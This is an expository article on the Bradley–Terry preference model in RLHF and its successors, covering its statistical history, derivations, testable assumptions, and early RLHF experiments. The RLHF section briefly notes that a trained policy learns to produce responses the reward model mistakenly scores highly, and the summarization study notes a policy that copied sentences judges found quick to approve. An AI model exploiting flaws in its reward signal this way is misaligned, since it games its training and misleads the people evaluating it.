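# The Bradley–Terry preference model in RLHF and its successors

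## What commitment are RLHF and its successors said to share?

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two things. It assigns each thing a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. It is now central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training technique that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry version of RLHF as canonical. In the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) find the same model in several of the methods designed to replace RLHF.

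RLHF and its successors are said to share, roughly, the commitment that when judges compare two responses to the same prompt, one number per response, inferred with the Bradley–Terry model, is enough to account for their choices. This commitment contains several assumptions, and a method can keep some while dropping others.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert gives the example of a strong model at this stage, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then goes on to senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been trained further, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call this further training post-training. Part of it uses worked examples to teach the model to follow instructions, and part rewards answers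 that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Preference training covers the remaining qualities, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness, which have no correct answer to check against.

To teach such qualities, developers could ask people to write ideal responses, to score responses one at a time, or to say which of two responses is better. The case for comparing predates its use on language models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents using a human overseer's preferences between short stretches of behaviour, without a reward signal from the environment. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of such methods, explains that comparisons suit some tasks because other kinds of guidance are difficult to give. If a simulated body has many joints and does not resemble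 a human one, a person can hardly steer it or tell whether a movement at a given moment is good. Choosing between two stretches of behaviour is more natural.

The argument also applies to text. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different commercial model, and asks which is better. Most readers can answer, including those who could not write either poem and would struggle to mark one out of ten. Lambert gives the rule of thumb that it is "far easier to judge than to generate". But the same lecture also shows two ChatGPT responses so close in content that a choice between them is mostly noise.

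Raters can also score single responses, and some developers keep these scores as extra information. But each rater must then apply the scale consistently, and all raters must agree on what a 4 out of 5 means. Comparing two responses is less demanding but records less information, and developers often discard part of what they collect. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. According to Lambert, the developers then reduced these answers to a binary signal for training, which removed the distinction between strong and slight preferences.

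Comparisons leave a practical gap. A record that one response beat another is not a quantity that training can push upwards, and it contains no information about a third response that no judge has seen. The Bradley–Terry model fills the gap by turning comparisons into scores. In words, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score. In symbols, with r for the score:

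P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A has score 1 and B has score 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so judges should choose A in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Scores of 101 and 100 give 0.73 again, because only the difference counts. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well in RLHF, which is a weaker claim than saying that people actually choose this way.

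### RLHF, DPO and RLAIF

RLHF has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between its responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives each prompt and response one number. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. If the score were the only objective, the policy would learn to produce responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of the reference policy, which is the model as it was before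 preference training. A coefficient, beta, sets the penalty's weight.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, removes the separate reward model. For a given reward and beta, RLHF's objective has one best policy, and the reward can be recovered from that policy's probabilities, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The policy can therefore supply the scores itself. A response scores high if the policy gives it a much larger probability than the reference policy does. Developers fit these scores to a fixed set of comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, without reinforcement learning. According to Raheja and Pochhi, RLHF makes two approximations: it converts choices between pairs into a reward for each response, and it relies on a reward model to score responses unlike those in its training data. They describe DPO as a partial departure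 because it drops the separate reward model but still converts choices into rewards.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human judge and picks the better of two responses. The remaining steps can stay as they are in RLHF, or the AI-made comparisons can go into DPO. Lambert attributes the spread of synthetic data to its price and to how easily developers can revise it, and he dates reliable AI judgments to models of the GPT-4 class. Comparisons can also be derived from separate ratings of each response rather than from a direct choice between two. UltraFeedback, which Lambert calls the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

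### The four parts of the commitment

RLHF, DPO and RLAIF share a description that combines four assumptions: comparison data, a scalar reward, a logistic link and pooling. A method could drop any one of these and keep the other three.

| Part | What it assumes | A change that drops only this part |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | The feedback consists of choices between two responses to the same prompt. | Show judges one response at a time, ask "good or bad?", and let the logistic function of its score be the probability of "good". |
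| Scalar reward | One number per response is enough to explain the choices. | Fit a number to each pair of responses, instead of one to each response. |
| Logistic link | Score differences become choice probabilities through the logistic function. | Use the cumulative normal curve, so that scores of 1 and 0 give 0.84 instead of 0.73. |
| Pooling | One set of scores serves all judges. | Fit a separate set of scores for each judge. |

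Criticism of "the Bradley–Terry assumption" often concerns only one of these parts. Lambert objects in the lecture that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into a single number. This is an objection to the scalar reward, and it would still apply if developers replaced the logistic function with another curve. Whose taste the number represents is a question about pooling, and it would arise even if one number described each judge perfectly. If half the judges choose A over B nine times in ten and the other half do so one time in ten, the pooled probability is 0.5 and the fitted scores of A and B are equal, although no judge is indifferent between them.

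Published methods seldom fit the table's divisions neatly. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from labels that mark a single response as good or bad, so it needs no comparisons. Its loss also draws on prospect theory, an account of human decisions in which losses weigh more than gains of the same size, so KTO changes more than the data. Identity preference optimization (IPO) is closer to DPO. It keeps the comparisons and the scores but replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which pulls the gap between the two responses' scores towards a fixed target. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the scalar reward with the probability that one response beats another, and looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy can exist even when judges tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of single scores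 can reproduce.

As an alternative to pooling, Raheja and Pochhi point to methods that assume several hidden types of judge and estimate scores for each type. They also report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot reveal these types, so judges would have to rank three or more responses. If so, a developer who abandons pooling in this way must also loosen the requirement of comparison data.

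The logistic link and the scalar reward also depend on each other. Any probability p strictly between 0 and 1 is the logistic function of its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so the logistic link excludes nothing if every pair can have its own log-odds. The link becomes testable when combined with a scalar reward, because the log-odds of preferring A to C must then equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C.

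Many differences between methods lie outside the four parts. Raheja and Pochhi sort methods along three axes: the choice of preference model, how a method keeps the policy near its starting point, and whether it trains on fresh responses or on a fixed dataset. The Bradley–Terry model falls under only the first. Simple preference optimization (SimPO), for instance, discards the reference policy, and they still class it under Bradley–Terry. They also class group relative policy optimization (GRPO) under Bradley–Terry, which needs some care because GRPO is an algorithm for updating a policy from rewards of any origin, including rewards from a program that checks mathematical answers without any judge comparing responses.

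### Hard core, protective belt and negative heuristic

The philosophy of science has a vocabulary for asking whether researchers who use these methods merely share a convenient formula or defend it as a matter of principle. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, developed this vocabulary to address how scientists respond to contrary evidence. Karl Popper had argued that a theory is scientific only if its holders can specify in advance what would refute it. Lakatos observed that scientists do not drop a theory merely because facts contradict it, but call those facts anomalies and continue to use the theory.

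In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) proposed judging research programmes rather than single hypotheses. Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to give up. In Newtonian science, these are the three laws of mechanics and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the hard core, and members may revise or replace these hypotheses when a prediction fails. The Newtonian belt includes assumptions about which bodies are in a planetary system, how the atmosphere bends light, and how telescopes work.

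The belt can protect the core because a failed prediction does not establish which of its premises is false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. Newton's laws, for example, imply what an astronomer will see on a given night only when combined with assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies in the sky. If the observation disagrees, the error could be in the laws or in the assumptions. The programme's negative heuristic is the rule that the belt is always blamed and the core never is. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, therefore attributed the core's immunity to a "methodological decision" by the programme's adherents, and not to any special certainty of the laws.

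He illustrated the rule with an invented case. A planet strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian proposes that a small unknown planet is disturbing it, calculates the unknown planet's orbit, and asks for a larger telescope to find it. When the telescope finds nothing, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, works out where the cloud must be, and sends a satellite. When the satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian begins to doubt the theory behind the satellite's instruments, but at no stage questions the four laws.

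Lakatos thought it reasonable to shield a core, as the Newtonian in this story does, for as long as the programme kept predicting new facts and some of the predictions came true. Every theory he admired had left some facts unexplained. His standard example of such a prediction was Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet 72 years ahead. He called a programme degenerating if it only adjusts its belt to accommodate known facts. Calling an assumption a hard core therefore describes how people treat it, without judging whether they are right to do so.

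For the Bradley–Terry model to be a hard core, researchers would have to treat it as Newtonians treat gravitation. Suppose the fitted scores imply that judges choose A over B 73 times in 100, but new judges choose it 55 times. Researchers could blame careless judges, vague instructions, too few comparisons or too small a reward model, and any of these might be the cause. If the policy then turned out badly, they could increase the weight of the KL penalty. The model would be a hard core if researchers always stopped at such explanations and nobody in the programme accepted "these choices do not come from a difference of two scores" as a possible one. It would be part of the protective belt, or simply a tool, if researchers replaced it whenever something else fitted better.

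The published descriptions give evidence both for and against treating the Bradley–Terry model as the hard core of RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi introduce the standard RLHF procedure under the heading "The Orthodoxy", and Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings. Yet Lambert also calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", and for each of the four parts, researchers have published methods that drop it. Some parts may also be more central than others. Researchers could readily give up the logistic function and still assign each response a single number, in which case the hard core would be the scalar reward and not the whole Bradley–Terry model.

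## What does the Bradley–Terry model assert about choices?

The formula that turns scores into choice probabilities is much older than reward models. Psychologists, statisticians and chess officials developed it, or similar formulas, to measure things like the quality of handwriting, the effects of experimental treatments and the strength of chess players. In every use, the model implies that the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats C together determine the probability that A beats C, which can be tested.

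### Handwriting, chess and experimental treatments

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting, one of his examples in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, which he called a discriminal process, and he left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. An observer prefers one specimen to another when the two reactions differ on that occasion. Nobody can check such a preference against a correct answer. Thurstone accepted this in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), where he described the proportions in his law as proportions of similar judgments, not correct ones. He later called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the law still allows formal checks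 of internal consistency.

In a paper that historians date to 1928 or 1929, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed a way to rank chess players. Tournament organisers ranked them by games won, as he noted at the start of the paper (in English, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*). This is reasonable if all the players meet equally often, but not if some have faced stronger opponents than others. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength u and assumed that player A beats player B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)). He then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924.

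Bradley and Terry reached the same formula in 1952 while trying to compare experimental treatments, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes a passage in which they recommend using the logarithms of the strengths for this purpose, because the logarithms lie on a linear scale. The score r in RLHF is such a logarithm. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a more general law for choices from sets of any size, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula for sets of two.

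Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, began work on chess ratings in 1959. He wanted a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings gives an expected result, even if they have never met. Glickman traces the basis of this system to Zermelo's model. However, in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, which is closer to Thurstone's model. The American and world chess federations later programmed their computers with the logistic formula instead. In that formula, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a difference of 1 between two Bradley–Terry scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

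### Deriving the formula from Luce's choice axiom

Suppose a judge picks the best of three responses, choosing A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. If C is no longer available, Luce's choice axiom requires the judge to choose between A and B in the same ratio as before, 2 to 1. The probability of A rises to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. In general, let T be the full set of responses and S any smaller set that contains response i. The axiom is then:

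P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over all k in S)

The Bradley–Terry model follows in a few lines, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Give each response a strength π proportional to its probability of winning in the full set. For the set that contains only A and B, the axiom becomes:

P(A ≻ B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Dividing the top and bottom of Zermelo's formula by π(A), and writing r for the logarithm of π, gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is σ(r(A) − r(B)).

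The derivation assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B stays the same whatever other options are available. Luce defended this assumption for simple decisions. He accepted that in complex ones people may narrow down their options in stages, and that the stages can affect the result.

Near-duplicates are a problem for Luce's axiom. Suppose judges split evenly between responses A and B, and then a third response, B′, is added that differs from B by one comma. Judges would probably still choose A about half the time and divide the other half between B and B′, but the axiom implies that each response is chosen a third of the time. The Bradley–Terry model still fits the pairwise choices, because all three pairwise probabilities are 0.5 and three equal scores reproduce them exactly. Luce's axiom is therefore a stronger assumption than pairwise comparisons alone require.

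### Deriving the formula from noisy impressions

Thurstone's idea that a judge's reaction varies also leads to the same formula. Suppose a judge's impression of response A on a given occasion is r(A) + ε(A), where r(A) is a fixed score and ε(A) is random noise. The impression of B is r(B) + ε(B), and the judge chooses whichever response has the higher value. The formula for the choice probability then depends on the distribution of the noise.

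The Bradley–Terry model results if the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel variable is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write d for r(A) − r(B). The judge prefers A whenever ε(B) is less than d + ε(A), and the probability of this takes three steps to calculate:

1. If ε(A) has the value x, the probability that ε(B) is less than d + x is exp(−e^(−(x + d))).
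2. The density of ε(A) at x is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)). Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over all x gives the overall probability.
3. Substituting t = e^(−x) reduces the integral to ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt from 0 to infinity. This equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), or σ(d).

The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so Gaussian noise replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. This gives Thurstone's model in the form most later researchers use.

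Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why a judge's impressions might have Gumbel noise. An overall sensation might result from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal curve, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, its distribution approaches one of three extreme-value distributions, the most notable of which is the Gumbel, and each of the three leads to Bradley–Terry. By this argument, judges who weigh every sentence of a response should be closer to Thurstone's model, and judges who react to its most striking feature should be closer to Bradley–Terry. But a good fit to Bradley–Terry would not confirm that the noise is Gumbel, because Hamilton and colleagues show that the formula also follows if impressions have exponential distributions.

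These derivations also assume that the noise has the same spread for every response. In chess, if two players' performances have equal spreads, the spread of the difference between them is 1.41 times that of either player. If one player is twice as erratic as the other, the spread of the difference is 1.49 times their average spread, and Elo judged the resulting bias small. The noise can also be correlated, and Thurstone's full law contains a term for this.

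### The loop condition

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal r(A) − r(B). If the log-odds are added up around a loop of comparisons, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

The log-odds around every loop must therefore sum to zero, whatever the scores are. Researchers can check this from the choice frequencies without fitting scores.

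Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.8. The odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, for A against B, and 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, for B against C. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so under the model the odds for A against C must be 9.33, which is a probability of 9.33 / 10.33, or 0.903. If judges prefer A to C with probability 0.8 instead, their choices violate the model. The choices are still transitive because judges usually prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C.

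The condition allows occasional cycles. In the example, suppose judges make one independent comparison for each of the three pairs. They choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.097, or about 5.4%. They complete the opposite cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.903, which is also about 5.4%. Under the model, then, roughly one in nine such sets of three comparisons forms a cycle, and the two directions are equally likely. A persistent tendency to cycle in one direction would violate the condition.

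The loop condition is also sufficient for the model, provided that no probability is exactly 0 or 1. The statistician I. J. Good derived the Bradley–Terry formula from it in 1955. To see why it is sufficient, we can give one response, C, a score of zero and every other response a score equal to its log-odds against C. If the log-odds around every loop sum to zero, the differences between these scores equal the log-odds of every other pair.

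The model places more constraints on choice probabilities as the number of responses grows. With two responses, there is one choice probability and one score difference, so the model fits any data. With three, there are three probabilities but only two independent score differences, so the probabilities must satisfy one condition. With ten, there are 45 probabilities and nine independent differences, which leaves 36 conditions. A dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt cannot test whether these conditions hold.

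Violations can also be hard to see in the fitted scores. Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that under the Bradley–Terry model, given how often each pair was compared, each response's number of wins contains all the information the data provide about the scores, regardless of which opponents it beat. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the fitted scores are the same as if all three results were reversed. To find a systematic cycle, researchers have to look at the comparisons themselves.

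### How much depends on the logistic curve

Hamilton recalls being asked as a doctoral student why someone should choose Bradley–Terry over Thurstone's model, and replying vaguely about simplicity and analytic convenience. In practice, the two models usually give very similar fits, but they diverge when one side almost always wins.

In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, Thurstone's model gives A a probability of 0.914 against C, compared with 0.903 under Bradley–Terry. Distinguishing these figures reliably would take thousands of comparisons between A and C. The table shows the chance of an upset (judges preferring C to A) for this case and three others.

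| A preferred to B | B preferred to C | Upset rate, Bradley–Terry | Upset rate, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 30.8% | 30.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | about 1 in 9,800 | about 1.6 in a million |

In the last row, the two models' predictions differ by a factor of about 60. Human comparisons would rarely show which is right, because a judge who clicks the wrong button one time in a hundred would produce far more upsets than either model predicts.

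Elo saw the same pattern in chess. His normal and logistic tables both give the stronger player an expected score of 0.76 for a 200-point lead, but for a 600-point lead the normal table gives 0.983 and the logistic table 0.969. He outlined an experiment in which four players, each rated 200 points below the one before, would play long matches against one another. The results for players 400 and 600 points apart could show which curve fits better, but by his account nobody had run such a test. If draws are ignored, the first and last players would need roughly 500 games for the gap between the two predictions to reach twice the standard error. Elo nevertheless thought the logistic formula might describe large rating differences better, because extreme results in long series of measurements are more frequent than the normal curve implies.

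Which of these curves we use therefore matters little for evenly matched responses, but it does matter when someone uses fitted scores to predict choices between responses of very different quality.

### Transitive choices that do not fit

Between the exact figure of 0.903 and no restriction at all lie several weaker assumptions. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) set them out in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. Suppose there is an order in which A is above B and B is above C. Three versions of stochastic transitivity, meaning transitivity for probabilities, are then:

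- **Weak:** judges prefer the higher-placed response in each pair with probability at least 0.5.
- **Moderate:** the probability for A over C is at least the smaller of the probabilities for A over B and B over C.
- **Strong:** the probability for A over C is at least the larger of those two probabilities.

Rastogi and colleagues also define parameter-based models, which give each response a score and pass score differences through a curve that never falls and treats the two responses symmetrically. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model are both examples. The next table shows which probabilities each assumption allows for A against C if the other two probabilities are again 0.7 and 0.8.

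| Assumption | Permitted probability of preferring A to C |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.903 |
| Thurstone | 0.914 |
| Scores with some other curve | 0.8 or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 0.8 or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | 0.7 or more |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 0.5 or more |
| No model | anything |

The assumptions are nested. Any probabilities that satisfy Bradley–Terry or Thurstone's model come from a parameter-based model, every parameter-based model is strongly transitive, strong transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. A probability of 0.85 for A against C violates the Bradley–Terry model but can still fit scores with a different curve. A probability of 0.75 is too low for scores with any curve. A probability of 0.6 preserves only the order of the responses, and 0.4 produces a preference cycle.

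With three responses, scores with an unspecified curve allow the same range as strong transitivity. The difference appears with four. Suppose the order is A, B, C, D and judges have these preferences:

| Pair | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.60 |
| C and D | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.75 |
| B and D | 0.80 |
| A and D | 0.85 |

These choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but giving each item a single score cannot produce them. Judges prefer A to B more often than C to D, so the score gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D. Adding the gap between B and C to both shows that A must be further above C than B is above D. Yet judges prefer B to D more often than A to C. Changing the curve that converts score differences into probabilities does not help, because a larger difference never gives a lower probability.

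A preference cycle is enough to refute the assumption that each response has a single scalar reward, but choices without cycles can violate it too. Judges can agree on a complete ranking of the responses and still make choices that no assignment of one number per response would produce. Whether people's judgments of text behave this way is an empirical question, which a later section addresses.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

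The model depends only on score differences, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, even when the model fits perfectly. Analysts must therefore set the zero point by convention. Zermelo made the strengths in his chess example add up to 100. Elo kept 2000 as his reference point for a strong club player because American players were used to it.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example using Thurstone's model, which leaves the same constant free. In Vienna, 303 economics students compared six European business schools as places to spend a semester abroad. With Stockholm's score set to zero, London's is 0.982 and Paris's is 0.561, a difference that implies students prefer London to Paris with probability 0.66. Stockholm's zero does not mean that students were indifferent to going there. Cattelan points out that two people can make identical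 choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

The same limit applies to separate sets of comparisons. Results from two studies can be placed on one scale only if the studies have at least one object in common. In RLHF, judges compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for medical advice does not mean that judges consider the poem better.

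Maximum likelihood can also fail to give a finite score. If response A wins all its comparisons, raising its score always makes the observed results more probable, so no finite score fits best. A lead of 5 over another response gives A a win probability of 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995, but no finite lead gives exactly 1. Elo met the same problem with his performance formula, which gives no definite rating to players who won every game.

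In 1957, Lester Ford stated the condition that rules this out. No matter how the responses are divided into two groups, some response in the second group must have beaten some response in the first. This excludes an unbeaten response, and also a group whose members lose only to one another. If the condition holds, the scores are finite and unique, apart from the added constant.

When the condition fails, statisticians can still keep the scores finite. Cattelan describes methods that penalise extreme scores. Glickman points to Bayesian methods, which start with a prior distribution over the scores and update it with the results, so that an unbroken run of wins cannot push a score to infinity. The problem is not rare in preference data. If judges compare two responses to a prompt just once, one is unbeaten and the other has never won. Fitted to that comparison alone, the model would put an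 infinite gap between their scores. The gap stays finite only if something else limits it, such as a penalty, a prior or what a reward model has learned from other prompts.

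## How does RLHF turn comparisons into a reward and a policy?

Zermelo fitted a separate strength to each chess player. A reward model instead computes scores from the text, so each comparison also changes the scores of responses that no judge has compared. Developers can then collect a single comparison per prompt and still obtain usable scores. RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to define the reward model's loss, the quantity that training minimises. The Bradley–Terry model also sets the scale of the scores, which affects how strongly the policy favours one response over another.

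### Learning a reward from short clips

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari video games. Judges watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds. They could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". They took three to five seconds to answer on average.

The network gives a reward to every step of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of these rewards. Write R(1) and R(2) for the two sums. The probability that a judge prefers clip 1 is then:

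P(1 ≻ 2) = e^(R(1)) / (e^(R(1)) + e^(R(2)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to summed rewards. Summing adds the assumption that judges do not care when in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues mention that weighting steps by their timing would also have been reasonable.

They trained the network with the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, μ(1) and μ(2) are the shares of the judge's vote that go to each clip:

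loss = −[μ(1) log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ(2) log P(2 ≻ 1)]

If the judge chose clip 1, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the network's predicted probability of that choice. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Minimising the total loss over all comparisons is the same as maximum likelihood, the method Zermelo used.

Christiano and colleagues departed from the plain model in three ways. They entered a tie as half a vote for each clip, which makes the loss smallest when the two scores are equal. The fit therefore treats a tie in the same way as two judges who disagree. They threw away "can't tell" answers, for which the model has no place because it assigns a choice probability to every pair. They also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to:

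0.9 × P(1 ≻ 2) + 0.05

This probability never rises above 0.95, however large the gap between the scores. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better. If a judge clicks the wrong button on a pair whose scores differ by 10, the loss is about 10 under the plain model but about 3 under the amended one, so the mistake distorts the scores much less. Of the four parts of the commitment, the amendment changes the logistic link. Log-odds no longer sum to zero around a loop, but choices still depend on the difference between two scores.

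On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons per game gave mixed results. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent outperformed one trained by a similar algorithm on the real score, because judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so some of the variation between games could be chance. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

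Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against numerical scores, using a program instead of a human judge. On the robotics tasks, a network trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict the true total reward of each clip. On Atari, neither was consistently better. The program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so the experiment supports training on comparisons but doesn't test whether human choices follow the logistic curve.

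### From clips to text, 2019 to 2023

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to language models. Judges picked the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The paper modeled the probability of choosing response b as e^(r(b)) divided by the sum of e^(r(i)) over all four responses, and set the loss to minus the logarithm of that probability. This changes the comparison data but not the other three parts.

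The change matters because a formula for four options relies on Luce's choice axiom, which near-duplicate options can violate. Ziegler and colleagues usually drew the four responses from one policy and noted that similar responses played a large role in training.

With 5,000 such choices, they trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful style, and judges preferred its text to the original model's in 88% of cases. Summarization went less well, as the policy trained on 60,000 choices mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Judges still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers concluded that the judges were not evaluating the intended quality, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check.

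The next project addressed this problem by changing how it worked with judges. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained judges on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. They also went back to choices between two responses, with the loss that is now standard:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

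The study uses all four parts in their plain form. Judges marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss uses only which summary they preferred. The released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on written examples.

Stiennon and colleagues treated score differences as log-odds. They had excluded posts whose human-written summaries were very short or very long, and later found that the excluded summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average. They interpreted this as about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred, since e^0.5 is about 1.6. But the excluded summaries belong to different posts from the summaries they kept, so the figure depends on the free constant the network learned for each post.

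OpenAI changed the data again for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. Judges ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. When they shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because the same response kept reappearing. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. Lambert points out that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would count for more.

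Comparisons taken from a ranking also lack some of the inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If three responses have equal scores and a judge compares each pair independently, the three comparisons have a one in four chance of forming a cycle. A ranking never contains a cycle, because the judge has to put the responses in order, so we cannot tell from rankings whether an individual judge's pairwise choices would have been cyclical.

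Ouyang and colleagues encouraged judges to mark ties but dropped the ties before training, whereas Christiano and colleagues had counted them as half-votes. Ouyang and colleagues also ran a limited check on pooling different judges' comparisons. They divided their judges into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 69.6% accuracy for the judges left out and 72.4% for those included. The groups therefore had similar preferences, although judges within each group could still have disagreed.

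In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) kept the pairwise loss but excluded comparisons in which the judge had expressed only the weakest available preference. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other. Despite this conflict, a single model with a scalar reward learned to handle both when trained on both sets.

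They also tested the logistic link by checking how often judges had chosen the higher-scoring response at different score gaps. For a model trained only on helpfulness, the results closely followed the logistic curve. With both datasets combined, the model was slightly underconfident, and reward models became less reliable when both responses scored highly. This is good evidence that the link works on average, but weaker evidence for the Bradley–Terry model as a whole, because the loop condition concerns particular pairs, and errors on those can cancel out in an average.

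In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind researchers used information that the plain loss ignores by letting judges mark all the responses as bad. The loss then treated the judge as having preferred a "phantom" option with a score of 0. This changes the comparison data and also partly anchors the scores, because an "all bad" answer pushes the score of every response to that prompt below 0.

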